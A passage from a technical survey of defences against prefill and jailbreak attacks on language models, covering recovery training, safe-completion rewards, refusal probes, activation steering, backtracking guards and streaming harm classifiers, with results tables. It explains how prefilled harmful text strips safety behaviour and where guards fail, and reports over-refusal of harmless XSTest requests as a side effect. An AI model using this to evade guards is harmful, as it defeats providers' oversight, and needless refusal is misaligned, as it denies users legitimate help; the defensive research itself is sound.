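| Llama-3.1-8B, ShallowDefend | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, ShallowDefend | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

When the decision is right and the reply follows it, the reader receives no harmful text, whereas a model that recovers at token 200 has already shown some. The reply starts slightly later, by one second if the two lines take 50 tokens and the model writes 50 tokens a second.

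However, a decision at the start does not protect the text after it. Ma and colleagues forced the decision to "refuse" and then prefilled the reply with the first tokens of a harmful answer. A handful of tokens removed most of the untrained models' protection. The trained Llama model lost its protection gradually as the prefill grew, but the trained Qwen model ended up little better than the untrained one. Ma and colleagues consider such an attacker outside the threat they designed for, since a chat user controls only their own messages.

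*SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combines an initial risk check with recovery training. Before the model writes, a small classifier uses the model's internal activity to estimate how risky the input is. Clearly harmful inputs get a fixed refusal. Inputs that look harmless go to a copy of the model with the same recovery training that Qi and colleagues used, because the classifier often classifies prefilled attacks as harmless. For uncertain cases, the system compares the original model and the copy at each token.

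| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10-token prefill | 40-token prefill | Attack using nested fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5% | 68.5% | 23.0% |
| Recovery-trained copy alone | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.6% |
| Full system | 3.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |

The recovery-trained copy did better against prefills on its own than as part of the full system, likely because the full system sometimes returns control to the original model. The full system did better against the attack that wraps a request in layers of fiction. Fang and colleagues' results are some evidence that early decisions and recovery protect against different failures.

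Reasoning models can make such a decision in the reasoning they write before the answer. They can consider the request at length there, and if the service keeps the reasoning hidden, even a late recovery exposes nobody to harm. But *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (2026) considers attackers who can write into the reasoning as well as the answer, and the decision offers little protection against them. An attacker who can skip the reasoning avoids the decision altogether, as in the tests of GPT-OSS-120B.

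### Rewarding a safe output

Most of the methods described so far treat refusal as the right response to a harmful request. OpenAI dropped that assumption with GPT-5 in 2025. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a request for the exact current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a firework reliably. The person asking could be preparing a display or building a bomb. OpenAI's older o3 model, trained to either comply or refuse, treated the request as harmless and gave the figures. GPT-5 withheld them, pointed to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for the supplier.

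The reward penalizes responses that violate the safety policy, with larger penalties for more severe violations. It scores responses that stay within the policy on helpfulness. A response can be helpful by answering the question, or by explaining what it can't provide and offering a safe alternative. Refusing earns no extra reward, and a bare refusal scores poorly because it doesn't help the user. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that the model also learns to reason about the text of the policy before it answers.

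For partial outputs, this is an improvement on rewarding refusals. If the grader reads the whole response, two paragraphs of dangerous instructions still count as a violation even if an apology follows. Because the penalty is graded, training also favors smaller mistakes over larger ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-5's unsafe responses were less frequent and less severe than o3's. The two models differ in much more than their safety training, but the paper reports the same pattern in controlled experiments.

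Safe-completions make harmful passages less likely, but the reward still applies to the finished output, so the cleaning answer that recommends mixing bleach and ammonia before warning against it could earn full reward. A model that almost never starts badly also gets almost no practice at recovering, so a developer worried about prefills would still need recovery examples.

### Over-refusal and weaker answers

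Qi and colleagues reported that recovery training made a model slightly less useful. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Coalson and Hong applied the method to more models and found much larger losses. They measured how many of 50 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests from XSTest each model answered, and used MT-Bench to score its conversations on a scale up to 10.

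| Model | Average attack success | XSTest requests answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.2% → 2.2% | 72% → 30% | 6.0 → 5.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.9% → 2.2% | 98% → 26% | 6.4 → 3.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 40.9% → 2.6% | 98% → 40% | 6.8 → 4.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.5% → 39.6% | 100% → 100% | 6.8 → 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% → 9.0% | 94% → 98% | 7.0 → 4.8 |

Gemma-2-9B kept its scores on both tests but became only slightly safer, and its average accuracy on six other benchmarks fell from 67.5% to 51.4%. The three smallest models became much safer but refused most of the harmless XSTest requests. They still answered more than 95% of ordinary instructions, so a developer who tested only those would miss the problem. Coalson and Hong's own method kept more of the models' usefulness, and Llama-3-8B trained with it answered 92% of XSTest requests. However, they had trained on 200 other XSTest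 requests, which gives their method an advantage on this test.

Low MT-Bench scores also cast some doubt on the safety gains. A model whose score has fallen from 6.4 to 3.8 may give fewer harmful answers partly because it has become worse at answering in general. Brugere and colleagues measure coherence and directness alongside harm because, they warn, harm classifiers count evasive, off-topic and garbled replies as safe.

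Staged-Competence appears to have milder side effects. Kumar and colleagues found that scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points compared with ordinary DPO, and refusals on XSTest stayed at about 1% or less. Prefill attacks still succeeded 15% to 29% of the time. Backtracking had little effect on answer quality. Llama-3-8B scored 7.12 on MT-Bench with it, and the version without resets scored 6.67. The main drawback of backtracking was lost speed, because discarded text reduced the useful output per second by about 12% on the safety prompts. Making the reset token slightly less likely recovered most of that speed while keeping safety at a similar level.

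## Intervening while the model is writing

Recovery training works less well after long harmful passages. Qi and colleagues trained models on harmful answers cut off within the first 100 tokens. When *Any-Depth Alignment* supplied 500 harmful tokens instead, models with this training refused only about 40% of the time. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can also intervene during writing, without changing the weights, by stopping the response, adjusting the model's internal activity, or deleting a passage and having the model rewrite it.

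### Reopening the model's turn

Safety training teaches a model to refuse immediately after the fixed tokens that open its turn. Any-Depth Alignment, which researchers at ByteDance and three universities published in October 2025, inserts these tokens again in the middle of a response. This returns the model to the point where it learned to refuse, but with the harmful text already in its context.

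In the simpler version, called rethinking, the server pauses at regular checkpoints, such as every 100 tokens. It makes a temporary copy of the response, adds the opening tokens and lets the model write up to 20 more. If a refusal appears, the server sends it to the reader and ends the response. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the original.

In the second version, a linear probe reads the model's internal activity at the inserted tokens, without generating extra text, and the server stops the response if the probe classifies it as harmful. The developers trained the probe on harmless and harmful responses, sampled every 25 tokens up to token 500. It classified more than 99.5% of held-out samples correctly. Probes that read the activity at the response's own last token did consistently worse.

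To test long prefills, the developers fine-tuned a GPT model to answer harmful requests at length. Its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens, which let them supply openings of up to 2,500. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B after 500 harmful tokens, across four collections of requests:

| Defence | Refused or stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% |
| Recovery training | 47.0–61.3% |
| Rethinking | 79.2–93.6% |
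| Probe | 99.7–100% |

The probe stayed close to 100% on all the open models at every length. Outside researchers can't read Claude Sonnet 4's internal activity, but rethinking worked on it too. The model refused less than 25% of requests after a 100-token prefill, but with rethinking it refused more than 95%, even after a 500-token prefill.

These tests show that the method recognises a response that is already full of harmful text, but not how soon it would do so. In a separate test, the model wrote its own responses to four kinds of attack prompt, with a check every 25 tokens. The probe cut the average attack success rate on Gemma-2-9B from over 50% to 2%. But an attack counted as failed if any check triggered, no matter how much harmful text the model had already written. With checks every 100 tokens, a passage that turns harmful just after one check can run for about 75 words before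 the next.

The probe takes little computation because it reuses results that the model has already stored. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds, roughly the time the model needs to write one token, regardless of the response's length. A separate guard model took almost 500 milliseconds to read a 10,000-token response. Rethinking takes more computation than the probe, since a 20-token trial every 100 tokens makes the model write up to 20% more tokens.

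A model's return to refusing doesn't prove that it has recognised the harm. Kwon replaced the internal activity at the start of prefilled responses with average activity from harmful requests, and the model refused every time. But average activity from harmless requests had the same effect, so interrupting the continuation was enough to cause a refusal. Inserting the opening tokens also interrupts it. The probe is better evidence of recognition, because it must not flag harmless text.

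### How often it stops harmless answers

In the original tests on Gemma-2-9B, the probe flagged only 0.4% of answers to XSTest's harmless requests, and at most 1.8% on seven general benchmarks. Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, tested the probe on other models as a rival to their own defence, and the results depended heavily on who judged the answers:

| Model | Refusals without and with the probe, judged by WildGuard | The same, judged by DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
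|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6% → 8.4% | 6.8% → 6.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% → 21.2% | 2.8% → 3.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.0% → 40.8% | 4.4% → 4.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 12.0% → 60.4% | 9.2% → 12.8% |

A likely reason is that the probe stops an answer partway, and judges may disagree about whether the fragment is a refusal or an attempt to help. Either way, the user loses the rest of the answer. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 94% to 86% for Qwen3.5-4B and to 85% for Gemma-4-E4B, which suggests that the probe was cutting off harmless answers. Yang and colleagues had to train the probes for those two models themselves, so those probes may be part of the problem. Llama-3.1-8B lost no accuracy with the developers' own probe.

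### Topping up the refusal signal

J-Anchor adjusts the model's internal activity at each token, rather than waiting for a checkpoint, to keep the tendency to refuse from fading. It uses the Jacobian lens, which relates activity in the middle of a model to the words the model is inclined to write later. Yang and colleagues used the lens to find directions associated with refusal words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and a direction associated with words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". They express the signal along each direction in standard deviations above its average on harmless conversations.

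With a short prefill on Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal signal weakened more than the harm signal. In the 383 attacks that succeeded, the refusal signal fell from 1.57 at the start of the prefill to 0.72 at its end, and averaged 0.23 while the model wrote its continuation. The harm signal fell from 1.55 to 1.30, then averaged 1.15. In the 189 attacks that failed, the refusal signal averaged 1.58 during the continuation.

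J-Anchor takes its reference reading before the prefill, at the tokens that open the model's turn. If neither signal is clearly raised there, a gate leaves the response alone. Otherwise each refusal direction $i$ gets a target

$$z_i^\star = \rho\,\max\big(z_i^{\text{start}},\; z_{\text{harm}}^{\text{start}}\big)$$

where $\rho$ is 2 or 3, depending on the model. At each later token, J-Anchor makes up any shortfall:

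$$u' = u + \|u\| \sum_i \sigma_i\,\big[z_i^\star - z_i\big]_+\, d_i$$

Here $u$ is the model's activity, $d_i$ is the refusal direction, $\sigma_i$ converts standard deviations back into the original units, and the bracket is zero when there is no shortfall. Suppose the reference readings are 2 for refusal and 1.5 for harm, and $\rho$ is 3. The target is then 6, and a signal that has faded to 0.7 gets a correction of 5.3. The target is two or three times the original reading, although Yang and colleagues call this restoration. Once the model is writing freely, J-Anchor corrects a direction only when its signal drops below the original reading.

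The short prefill was a single sentence promising step-by-step instructions, followed by the number 1. For the long one, they supplied the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer from a model without refusals. These are the attack success rates on StrongREJECT, with refusals of XSTest's harmless requests alongside:

| Model | Short prefill | 500-token prefill | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2% → 1.0% | 90.4% → 0.3% | 7.6% → 7.6% |
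| Gemma-4-E4B | 82.7% → 0.0% | 92.3% → 0.0% | 12.0% → 16.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3% → 0.3% | 91.7% → 0.0% | 6.0% → 6.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.7% → 3.8% | 90.7% → 11.5% | 4.0% → 5.6% |

After Llama-3.1-8B received recovery training, the short prefill succeeded at most 1.0% of the time on each of the three collections of harmful requests, but the long prefill still succeeded 56% to 66% of the time.

The gate was essential for ordinary use. Without it, Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on a harder set of mathematics problems fell from 87% to 43%. Giving every request the same target raised XSTest refusals from 6.4% to 42.0%. The direction of the correction also mattered on three of the models, where corrections along random directions still let 53% to 81% of long prefills succeed. On Gemma-4-E4B, random directions cut the rate to 0.3%, so disruption alone was apparently enough to stop most prefills, as in Kwon's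 control.

A gate that reads only the conversation up to the start of the response can miss a disguised request. Yang and colleagues tried Crescendo, an attack that leads up to a harmful request over several turns, and added a 500-token prefill. The gate never opened in 16 of 100 conversations, and 13 of those ended in harmful responses, compared with one of the other 84. Any-Depth Alignment rereads the response as it grows, so it may catch harm that wasn't apparent from the request.

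A defence can fail because of where it measures the model's internal activity. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) found that five defences failed against prefills because they decided whether to act based on activity at the end of the input, where the prefill already makes it look like harmless compliance. The paper's own probe instead reads the first few tokens the model writes after the prefill.

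*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) instead mixes the model's next-token probabilities with those of a second, safety-trained model. With Llama-3.1-8B, mixing at just the first three steps raised refusals of harmful requests from 30.4% to 92.7%, as one would expect if the opening largely determines the outcome. Mixing also carried over the second model's caution, raising XSTest refusals from 5.6% to 40.0%.

### Going back and trying again

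A server can also delete the last part of a response and have the model write it again. Unlike with the reset tokens in the previous section, a guard, rather than the model, decides when to go back. In *CARE*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) hid the latest 40 tokens from the reader and ran a guard every 20 tokens. When the guard flagged the text, the server erased the hidden tokens, restored the model's earlier state and tried again, up to five times.

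Drawing new tokens, or resampling, helped little on its own. Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful responses to 12.28% of the test requests without any intervention and to 10.06% with resampling. The text before the hidden part remained, and the model tended to continue in the same direction. Asking the model to criticise what it had just written, starting with "oh I'm sorry, I just realized", lowered the rate to 4.53%. A similar opening without the request for criticism lowered it to 6.09%. Much of the benefit therefore came from using a prefill as a defence.

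Hu and colleagues also tested contrastive decoding, which lowers the probability of tokens that an unsafe model favours. Applying it at full strength to every token reduced the answers' win rate against GPT-4o's to nearly zero. When the server applied it only after a response was flagged, the win rate was about 50% and fewer responses were harmful (4.57%, against 6.55%).

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2025) goes back one claim at a time. Its decoder treats a claim as finished when a full stop or line break becomes likely and the claim has reached a minimum length. A guard then estimates how likely the text is to be safe and how likely it is to fall into each unsafe category. If the estimate for "safe" doesn't exceed the others by a set margin, the decoder returns to the end of the previous claim and writes a new claim from there. After too many failed attempts, it adds noise to the model's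 stored computations or masks parts of them to make the next attempt more varied.

Kang and colleagues tested this method on Llama models, using harmful requests and GCG's attack strings. It had the lowest risk scores of the six methods they compared and took about 7 seconds per response, or under 5 when it also stored the guard's computations. Writing ten full responses and choosing the safest took more than 40 seconds.

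Repeated attempts make the guard's mistakes matter more. Take the model that complies nine times in ten after "Sure, here is", and a guard that misses 10% of harmful continuations but never flags a safe one. If the server stops at the first flag, 9% of these responses are harmful and get through. If it keeps trying until the guard approves, the share is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1} \approx 47\%$$

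because the harmful continuations the guard catches get more chances to come back in a form that it misses. Switching to a refusal after a few failures avoids most of this.

### What the certificate guarantees

C-SafeGen also provides a statistical guarantee. The developer runs the system on $N$ calibration requests and records the guard's estimate of the probability that each response is unsafe. Let $\hat{R}$ be the average. One upper bound $\hat{r}$ is the value above $\hat{R}$ that solves

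$$\hat{R}\,\ln\frac{\hat{R}}{\hat{r}} + (1-\hat{R})\,\ln\frac{1-\hat{R}}{1-\hat{r}} = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. (The paper also computes a second bound from the binomial distribution and uses the smaller.) With an average of 5% over 200 requests and $\delta$ at 5%, this bound is 9.7%. With 2,000 requests it is 6.3%. A developer can test several settings in this way and keep those with a certified risk below, say, 10%, using a stricter $\delta$ for each to allow for the number of tests.

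The theorem as stated bounds the risk of an individual response, but its proof bounds only the average. An average of 5% could mean that one response in twenty is certainly unsafe and the rest are harmless. The guarantee also requires the model, guard and settings to stay unchanged and new requests to come from the same distribution as the calibration requests, a condition that fails when attackers adapt to the system.

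The certificate bounds the guard's estimate of risk. In the example above, the guard would give every approved response a low risk score, so the certificate would look excellent even though 47% of the responses were harmful. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the guard's quality. In their standard set-up, the same guard steers the decoder and supplies the risk score, so a low measured risk is weak evidence that the text was safe. A second guard, or human labels on a sample, would provide a more independent check.

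Another theorem in the paper, which is harder to accept, is that without the added noise, going back claim by claim produces approved responses in the same proportions as writing whole responses and discarding those the guard rejects. Suppose the model opens half its responses with a refusal, which the guard always approves, and half with "Sure, I can help with that." The guard approves that sentence too, but only 10% of the continuations. Discarding whole responses would leave 91% refusals, while going back one claim at a time leaves 50%, because the decoder never returns to the opening. The proof wrongly treats the chance of approval as the same after every beginning.

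This theorem also assumes that if the guard flags any part of a response, it would flag the finished response too. The answer about bleach and ammonia is a counterexample, because its first sentence is dangerous but the whole answer is good advice. The risk bound doesn't need this assumption.

### Access, computation and text already sent

| Method | Access needed | Extra computation | Text held back |
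|---|---|---|---|
| Any-Depth Alignment, rethinking | Control of the token sequence | Up to 20 tokens per check | Text since the last check, to prevent exposure |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | Reading internal activity | About 25 ms per check | Text since the last check, to prevent exposure |
| J-Anchor | Reading and changing internal activity | A correction in nearly half the layers at each token | None required |
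| CARE | Control of the model's stored state | A guard every 20 tokens, plus rewriting | 40 tokens |
| C-SafeGen | Token probabilities and the model's stored state | A guard after each claim, plus rewriting | The current claim |

Any-Depth Alignment and J-Anchor can run on a service that streams text immediately, although the reader still sees whatever the model wrote before it refused. Methods that go back and replace text need to hold it before showing it. For C-SafeGen, holding a 30-token claim delays the output by 0.6 seconds at 50 tokens a second, and each new attempt adds about the same delay.

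Deleting tokens on the server changes the text the model continues from, but not what is already on a reader's screen or in another program's memory. Suppose a service holds back the latest 40 tokens, harm starts at token 60, and the guard triggers at token 120. The reader has already received the text up to token 80, including 20 harmful tokens. If the server rewrites only the 40 tokens it held back, the model has to continue from 20 tokens of harmful text, where it is least likely to refuse. If the server also rewrites earlier tokens, the new version no longer matches what the reader has seen.

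## Classifiers that judge unfinished text

The earlier a guard classifier recognises harmful text, the less of it reaches the reader before the server intervenes. Most guards were trained on finished responses, and they are less reliable on a response that the model is still writing.

### Guards trained on finished responses

Li and colleagues, who distinguished full from partial detection, measured this loss by training four classifiers on complete responses and testing each in two ways. First, the classifier judged each finished response once. Then it judged every prefix of the response in turn, and the response counted as harmful once the classifier had flagged a set number of prefixes. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses.

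| Classifier | Score on finished responses | Score on prefixes | Harmless responses flagged, reading prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, 0.4B | 96.4 | 93.2 | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 95.7 | 88.8 | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.2 | 87.8 | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.8 | 78.6 | 36.8% |

On finished responses, the 7B classifier caught 92.3% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged only 6.7% of the harmless ones. When it read prefixes, it caught 98.4% of the harmful responses, so its drop in performance came entirely from false alarms. A classifier that checks every prefix has many more chances to raise a false alarm. In Li and colleagues' results, the more obvious problem is that such classifiers stop harmless responses, though the researchers had expected them to stop harmful ones too late.

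The 14-point drop may be somewhat overestimated. For each classifier, the researchers searched for the best combination of flagging threshold (up to 0.9) and number of flags required (up to 10). The 7B classifier did best with both settings at their maximum, so a wider search might have found a rule with fewer false alarms. The 7B classifier also did worse than the smaller ones on finished responses, which suggests that its training went less well.

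Still, published guards have the same weakness. Yu and colleagues tested several on StreamSafe, their own set of responses that include the model's reasoning. Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen had an F1 of 95.3 on the finished responses, but when it read them sentence by sentence, it flagged 45.4% of the safe ones at some point, and LlamaGuard3-8B flagged 59.4%. On four other benchmarks, Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen's false alarm rate ranged from 5% to 20%, so the rate depends a good deal on the text. Reasoning is probably a hard case because a model often discusses the danger of a request before it declines.

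### Labelling single words

To train a guard on unfinished text, developers need to know which parts of a response are harmful. Li and colleagues built FineHarm for this purpose, a dataset of about 29,000 requests and responses with a label for every sentence and every word. They took most of the responses from an existing dataset and generated more harmful ones with a model that doesn't refuse. A language model labelled the sentences, and the researchers then discarded any response whose sentence labels contradicted its overall label. Within each harmful sentence, they marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and the remaining words, such as prepositions and conjunctions, as harmless.

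They had tried two other ways of finding the harmful words. In one, they compared the probabilities that a safety-trained model and an uncensored model gave to each token. In the other, they had GPT-4o-mini delete words until the response was harmless. A 1.5B guard scored 89.9 when trained on labels from the first method, 92.8 on labels from the second and 97.9 on labels from word classes. These scores measure verdicts on whole responses, though, so they don't show that the labels were on the right words.

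The guard they trained on FineHarm, the Streaming Content Monitor, is a Qwen2.5 model with two scoring layers. One gives every token $t$ a harm score $c_t$. The other reads the model's activity at the last token and gives the whole response a score $c_{\text{hol}}$. Training minimises

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{tok}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{hol}} + \beta L_{\text{logic}}$$

The first two parts penalise wrong scores for tokens and for responses. The third part penalises a particular contradiction between them:

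$$L_{\text{logic}} = -\log\big(1 - c_{\text{hol}} + c_{\text{hol}} \cdot \max_t c_t\big)$$

If the response scores 0.9 but its most harmful token scores only 0.2, this loss is 1.27. If that token also scores 0.9, the loss falls to 0.09. The guard therefore learns that a harmful response must contain at least one harmful token. The loss barely penalizes the opposite contradiction, a harmful token in a harmless response, so training relies on the token labels to correct it. After training, the developers remove the response scorer, and the guard scores each token as it arrives.

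At 7B, the monitor had a macro F1 of 97.5 on prefixes, wrongly flagging 2.3% of harmless responses and missing 2.8% of harmful ones. Removing the third loss lowered macro F1 from 97.5 to 96.1 at 7B and from 97.9 to 92.5 at 1.5B.

The monitor stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens on average. It stopped about half within the first 10% and over 80% within the first 30%. Harmful responses in FineHarm average about 415 words, so 18% is very roughly 75 words. The percentage doesn't show how many of those words were harmful, because that depends on where the harm began.

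The labels are the weakest part of this work. In a harmful sentence such as "Leave the package by the office door", the rule marks "office" and "door" as harmful along with "package". A guard trained on such labels could learn to react to certain topics. Li and colleagues point out that their monitor mostly stops at nouns and verbs, but it learned this from the labels. The test responses also come from the same collection as the training data and were labeled the same way.

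*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) criticises the FineHarm labels as too unreliable for judging exactly where harm starts. It also objects that most unsafe responses turn harmful near the beginning. An even spread of harmful words through the responses doesn't rule out this bias, because a response that is harmful from start to finish also has an even spread. Li and colleagues had cited such a spread as evidence that their data avoids the bias. The report introduces SingStreamBench, a test set with manually checked labels, as a better measure of timing. *NExT-Guard* (2026) avoids the labelling problem with a guard that needs no token labels.

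### Using the scores to train the model itself

Li and colleagues also used their monitor's scores in DPO. Ordinary DPO gives every token of the harmful response the same weight. In their version, each token counts in proportion to its harm score $s_t$:

$$\gamma \sum_t s_t \log \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the fixed reference model and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the preference. Training then lowers the probability of the dangerous words most and leaves phrases like "Here are the steps" largely alone. In principle this could help with shallow alignment, because it directs the training at harmful words wherever they occur.

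The results were mixed. GPT-4.1 rated the responses of an uncensored Llama-3.1-8B from 1 to 10, with higher scores for less harm:

| Type of request | No safety training | Ordinary DPO | Token-level DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | 5.3 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Pornographic | 3.3 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| Crime | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Privacy | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Emotional harm | 2.3 | 2.6 | 7.2 |
| Physical harm | 3.9 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
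| Insults | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| Immoral acts | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

Most of token-level training's advantage over ordinary DPO came from the emotional harm category. For physical harm, token-level training showed none of the improvement that ordinary DPO did, and for crime and privacy all three models stayed near the bottom of the scale. Most of the averages are whole tenths, which would fit a test of only about ten requests per category. Li and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

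### Finding the first unsafe prefix

Another approach is to look for the earliest prefix at which a response has become unsafe. The best-known guard of this kind is Qwen3Guard-Stream, from the Qwen team at Alibaba. It is a Qwen3 model with an added layer that classifies the text after every token. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) also describes Qwen3Guard-Gen, a version that reads finished text and writes a verdict. Both versions come in three sizes and cover 119 languages and dialects.

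To place the boundary, the developers sample $M$ continuations from every prefix of an unsafe response. If $u$ is 1 when Qwen3Guard-Gen judges the completed text unsafe and 0 otherwise, the candidate boundary is

$$b = \min\Big\{\, t : \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} u\big(x,\; y_{\le t} \,\|\, \tilde{y}^{(m)}\big) > \frac{1}{2} \,\Big\}$$

A language model then checks the candidate. Prefixes before the boundary get the label "safe", and all prefixes from the boundary on get "unsafe" or "controversial".

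The controversial label is for content that some services would allow and others wouldn't. To find such cases, the Qwen team split its training data in two. It trained one strict and one lenient classifier on each half by changing the proportions of safe and unsafe examples, and used them to label the other half. The team labeled an example controversial when the two classifiers disagreed. A service can choose a strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, or a loose mode, which treats it as safe.

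Training on prefixes seems to remove most of the loss in performance from judging unfinished text. On six response benchmarks, Qwen3Guard-Stream's average F1 in strict mode was 2.5 to 3.2 points lower than that of Qwen3Guard-Gen at the same size. Li and colleagues' Qwen classifiers lost 7 to 14 points, though on different data.

### Forecasting the rest of the response

StreamGuard, the guard that *Predict, Don't React* introduced in April 2026, predicts how harmful a response is likely to become. Its target is the value of a prefix, the expected harm score of the completed response. The developers cannot compute this value exactly, because there are far too many possible continuations, so they estimate it from a sample:

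$$\hat{v}_t = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} O\big(x,\; y_{\le t} \,\|\, \tilde{y}^{(m)}\big)$$

Two Llama 3 models and two Qwen2.5 models each generate four continuations, 16 in total, and Qwen3Guard is the judge $O$. The guard then learns to predict $\hat{v}_t$ from the request and the prefix alone, so it doesn't need to generate continuations when a service uses it.

Suppose a harmful response begins "I can explain that. To build a bomb, first you must" and continues with instructions. If the judge gives every continuation a score of 0 or 1, the labels might be:

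| Prefix | Harmful continuations out of 16 | StreamGuard's target | Boundary label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 2 | 0.13 | Safe |
| "I can explain that." | 8 | 0.50 | Safe |
| The same, up to "first you must" | 15 | 0.94 | Unsafe if the checking model agrees |
| The same, plus the first instruction | 16 | 1.00 | Unsafe |

*Predict, Don't React* contrasts the two approaches with the prefix "To build a bomb, first you must". A boundary detector may still call it safe because it contains no instructions, while StreamGuard should already give it a high score. But Qwen3Guard-Stream's boundaries also come from sampled continuations, so it may also flag this prefix, depending on the model that checks the candidate boundary. The approaches differ more clearly in their targets, since StreamGuard's can take any value between 0 and 1 and can fall again if the response turns towards a refusal, while boundary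 labels stay unsafe to the end.

Sixteen samples give only a rough estimate. If the true value is 0.5, the estimate will often be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. Much of this error averages out because the guard learns from many training examples together.

For the same reason, copying the final verdict to every prefix can still teach a guard to forecast. Both safe and unsafe responses can start with the word "I", so a guard trained on copied labels minimizes its average error by predicting the share of those responses that are unsafe. That share is the guard's forecast for the prefix. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a guard with unpublished weights, learn from copied labels. Sampling makes each label less noisy and lets the developers choose which models supply the continuations, but it takes far more computation.

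On the 813 unsafe responses that test timing, StreamGuard did slightly better than the boundary detector. These are the results for the 8B models, with Qwen3Guard-Stream in strict mode:

| | Qwen3Guard-Stream | StreamGuard |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 89.9% | 92.6% |
| Late | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Missed | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| False alarms on XSTest responses | 4.6% | 4.5% |

The gain in on-time detection is about 22 responses. Most of the test responses are harmful from the first sentence, so there is little opportunity to predict harm before it appears. More detection can also mean more false alarms. Among the smaller models, the 3B StreamGuard missed fewer unsafe responses than the 4B Qwen3Guard-Stream (4.8%, against 6.3%) but had more false alarms (6.0%, against 4.9%).

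In the same test, Qwen3Guard-Stream had a lower false alarm rate in strict mode (4.6%) than in loose mode (5.4%). That shouldn't be possible under a single stopping rule, because strict mode flags everything that loose mode flags. Differences of a percentage point or less in this column therefore mean very little.

Developers can reuse the training targets for a model with a different tokenizer because the targets are attached to pieces of text. Boundary labels are tied to a token's number, which may mark a different place in the text when another tokenizer divides it. A Gemma guard with 1 billion parameters, trained with targets made for Llama, missed only 3.5% of the unsafe responses.

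### Stopping a response for what it might say

A guard that acts on a forecast will sometimes stop a response that contains nothing harmful and never would have. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on the costs. Let $h$ be the cost of letting a harmful response continue and $c$ the cost of cutting off a harmless one. Stopping is then the better choice when

$$V > \frac{c}{c+h}$$

where $V$ is the forecast. If the harmful response would be nine times as costly, the service should stop at any value above 0.1, even though nine out of ten responses stopped near that value would have been harmless. StreamGuard's default threshold of 0.5 treats the two errors as equally bad. That would be far too lenient for instructions to make a nerve agent, and perhaps about right for crude jokes.

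The calculation assumes that the service must either stop or continue. A service that can hold text back can let the model write another sentence before showing any more, and decide once the meaning is clearer. This delays the reader by a fraction of a second, which is usually better than losing a good answer. Acting on a forecast alone is easiest to defend when a service shows every token immediately, because the reader will have seen the harmful text by the time the harm is certain.

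StreamGuard's forecasts may also be wrong for the model it guards. Its targets come from continuations by Llama and Qwen models, but a service may use it with a model that recovers much better. If the sampled models go on to give instructions 80% of the time after some prefix and the guarded model does so only 10% of the time, the guard would learn a value of 0.8 where the right one is 0.1. The choice of sampled model did affect the results. The guard was on time in 93.8% of cases when all the continuations came from Llama-3-8B, but in only 85.9% when they came from Qwen2.5-7B.

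Developers also have to decide how pessimistic the forecast should be. In another experiment, StreamGuard's developers replaced the average of the 16 scores with the highest, or most pessimistic, score. The share of unsafe responses the guard detected on time rose from 92.6% to 95.1%, but false alarms rose from 4.5% to 6.8%. With the lowest score, false alarms fell to 4.1%, but on-time detection fell to 82.5%.

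A guard can also make its forecast almost entirely from the request. If 80% of responses to some request are harmful, 0.8 is the correct forecast before the first word. A guard that acts on this forecast will also stop the 20% that are safe, which might include an explanation of overdose thresholds for a nurse. *HaloGuard 2.0* found this problem in the first version of its guard, which could seldom tell a safe response from an unsafe one to the same request. That version flagged both responses in 45.8% of such pairs and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe response, although a guard that based its forecasts on the responses would be expected to make that mistake occasionally. On the unsafe responses, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm began.

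### Teaching a guard to read the answer

HaloGuard's developers tried to correct this reliance on the request by training on 106,043 new responses. Each safe response had an unsafe counterpart to the same request, with similar wording and length. About half of the unsafe responses began harmlessly, for example with a caveat or an overview, and turned harmful later. In training, tokens within 16 positions of where the harm began counted three times as much as the others.

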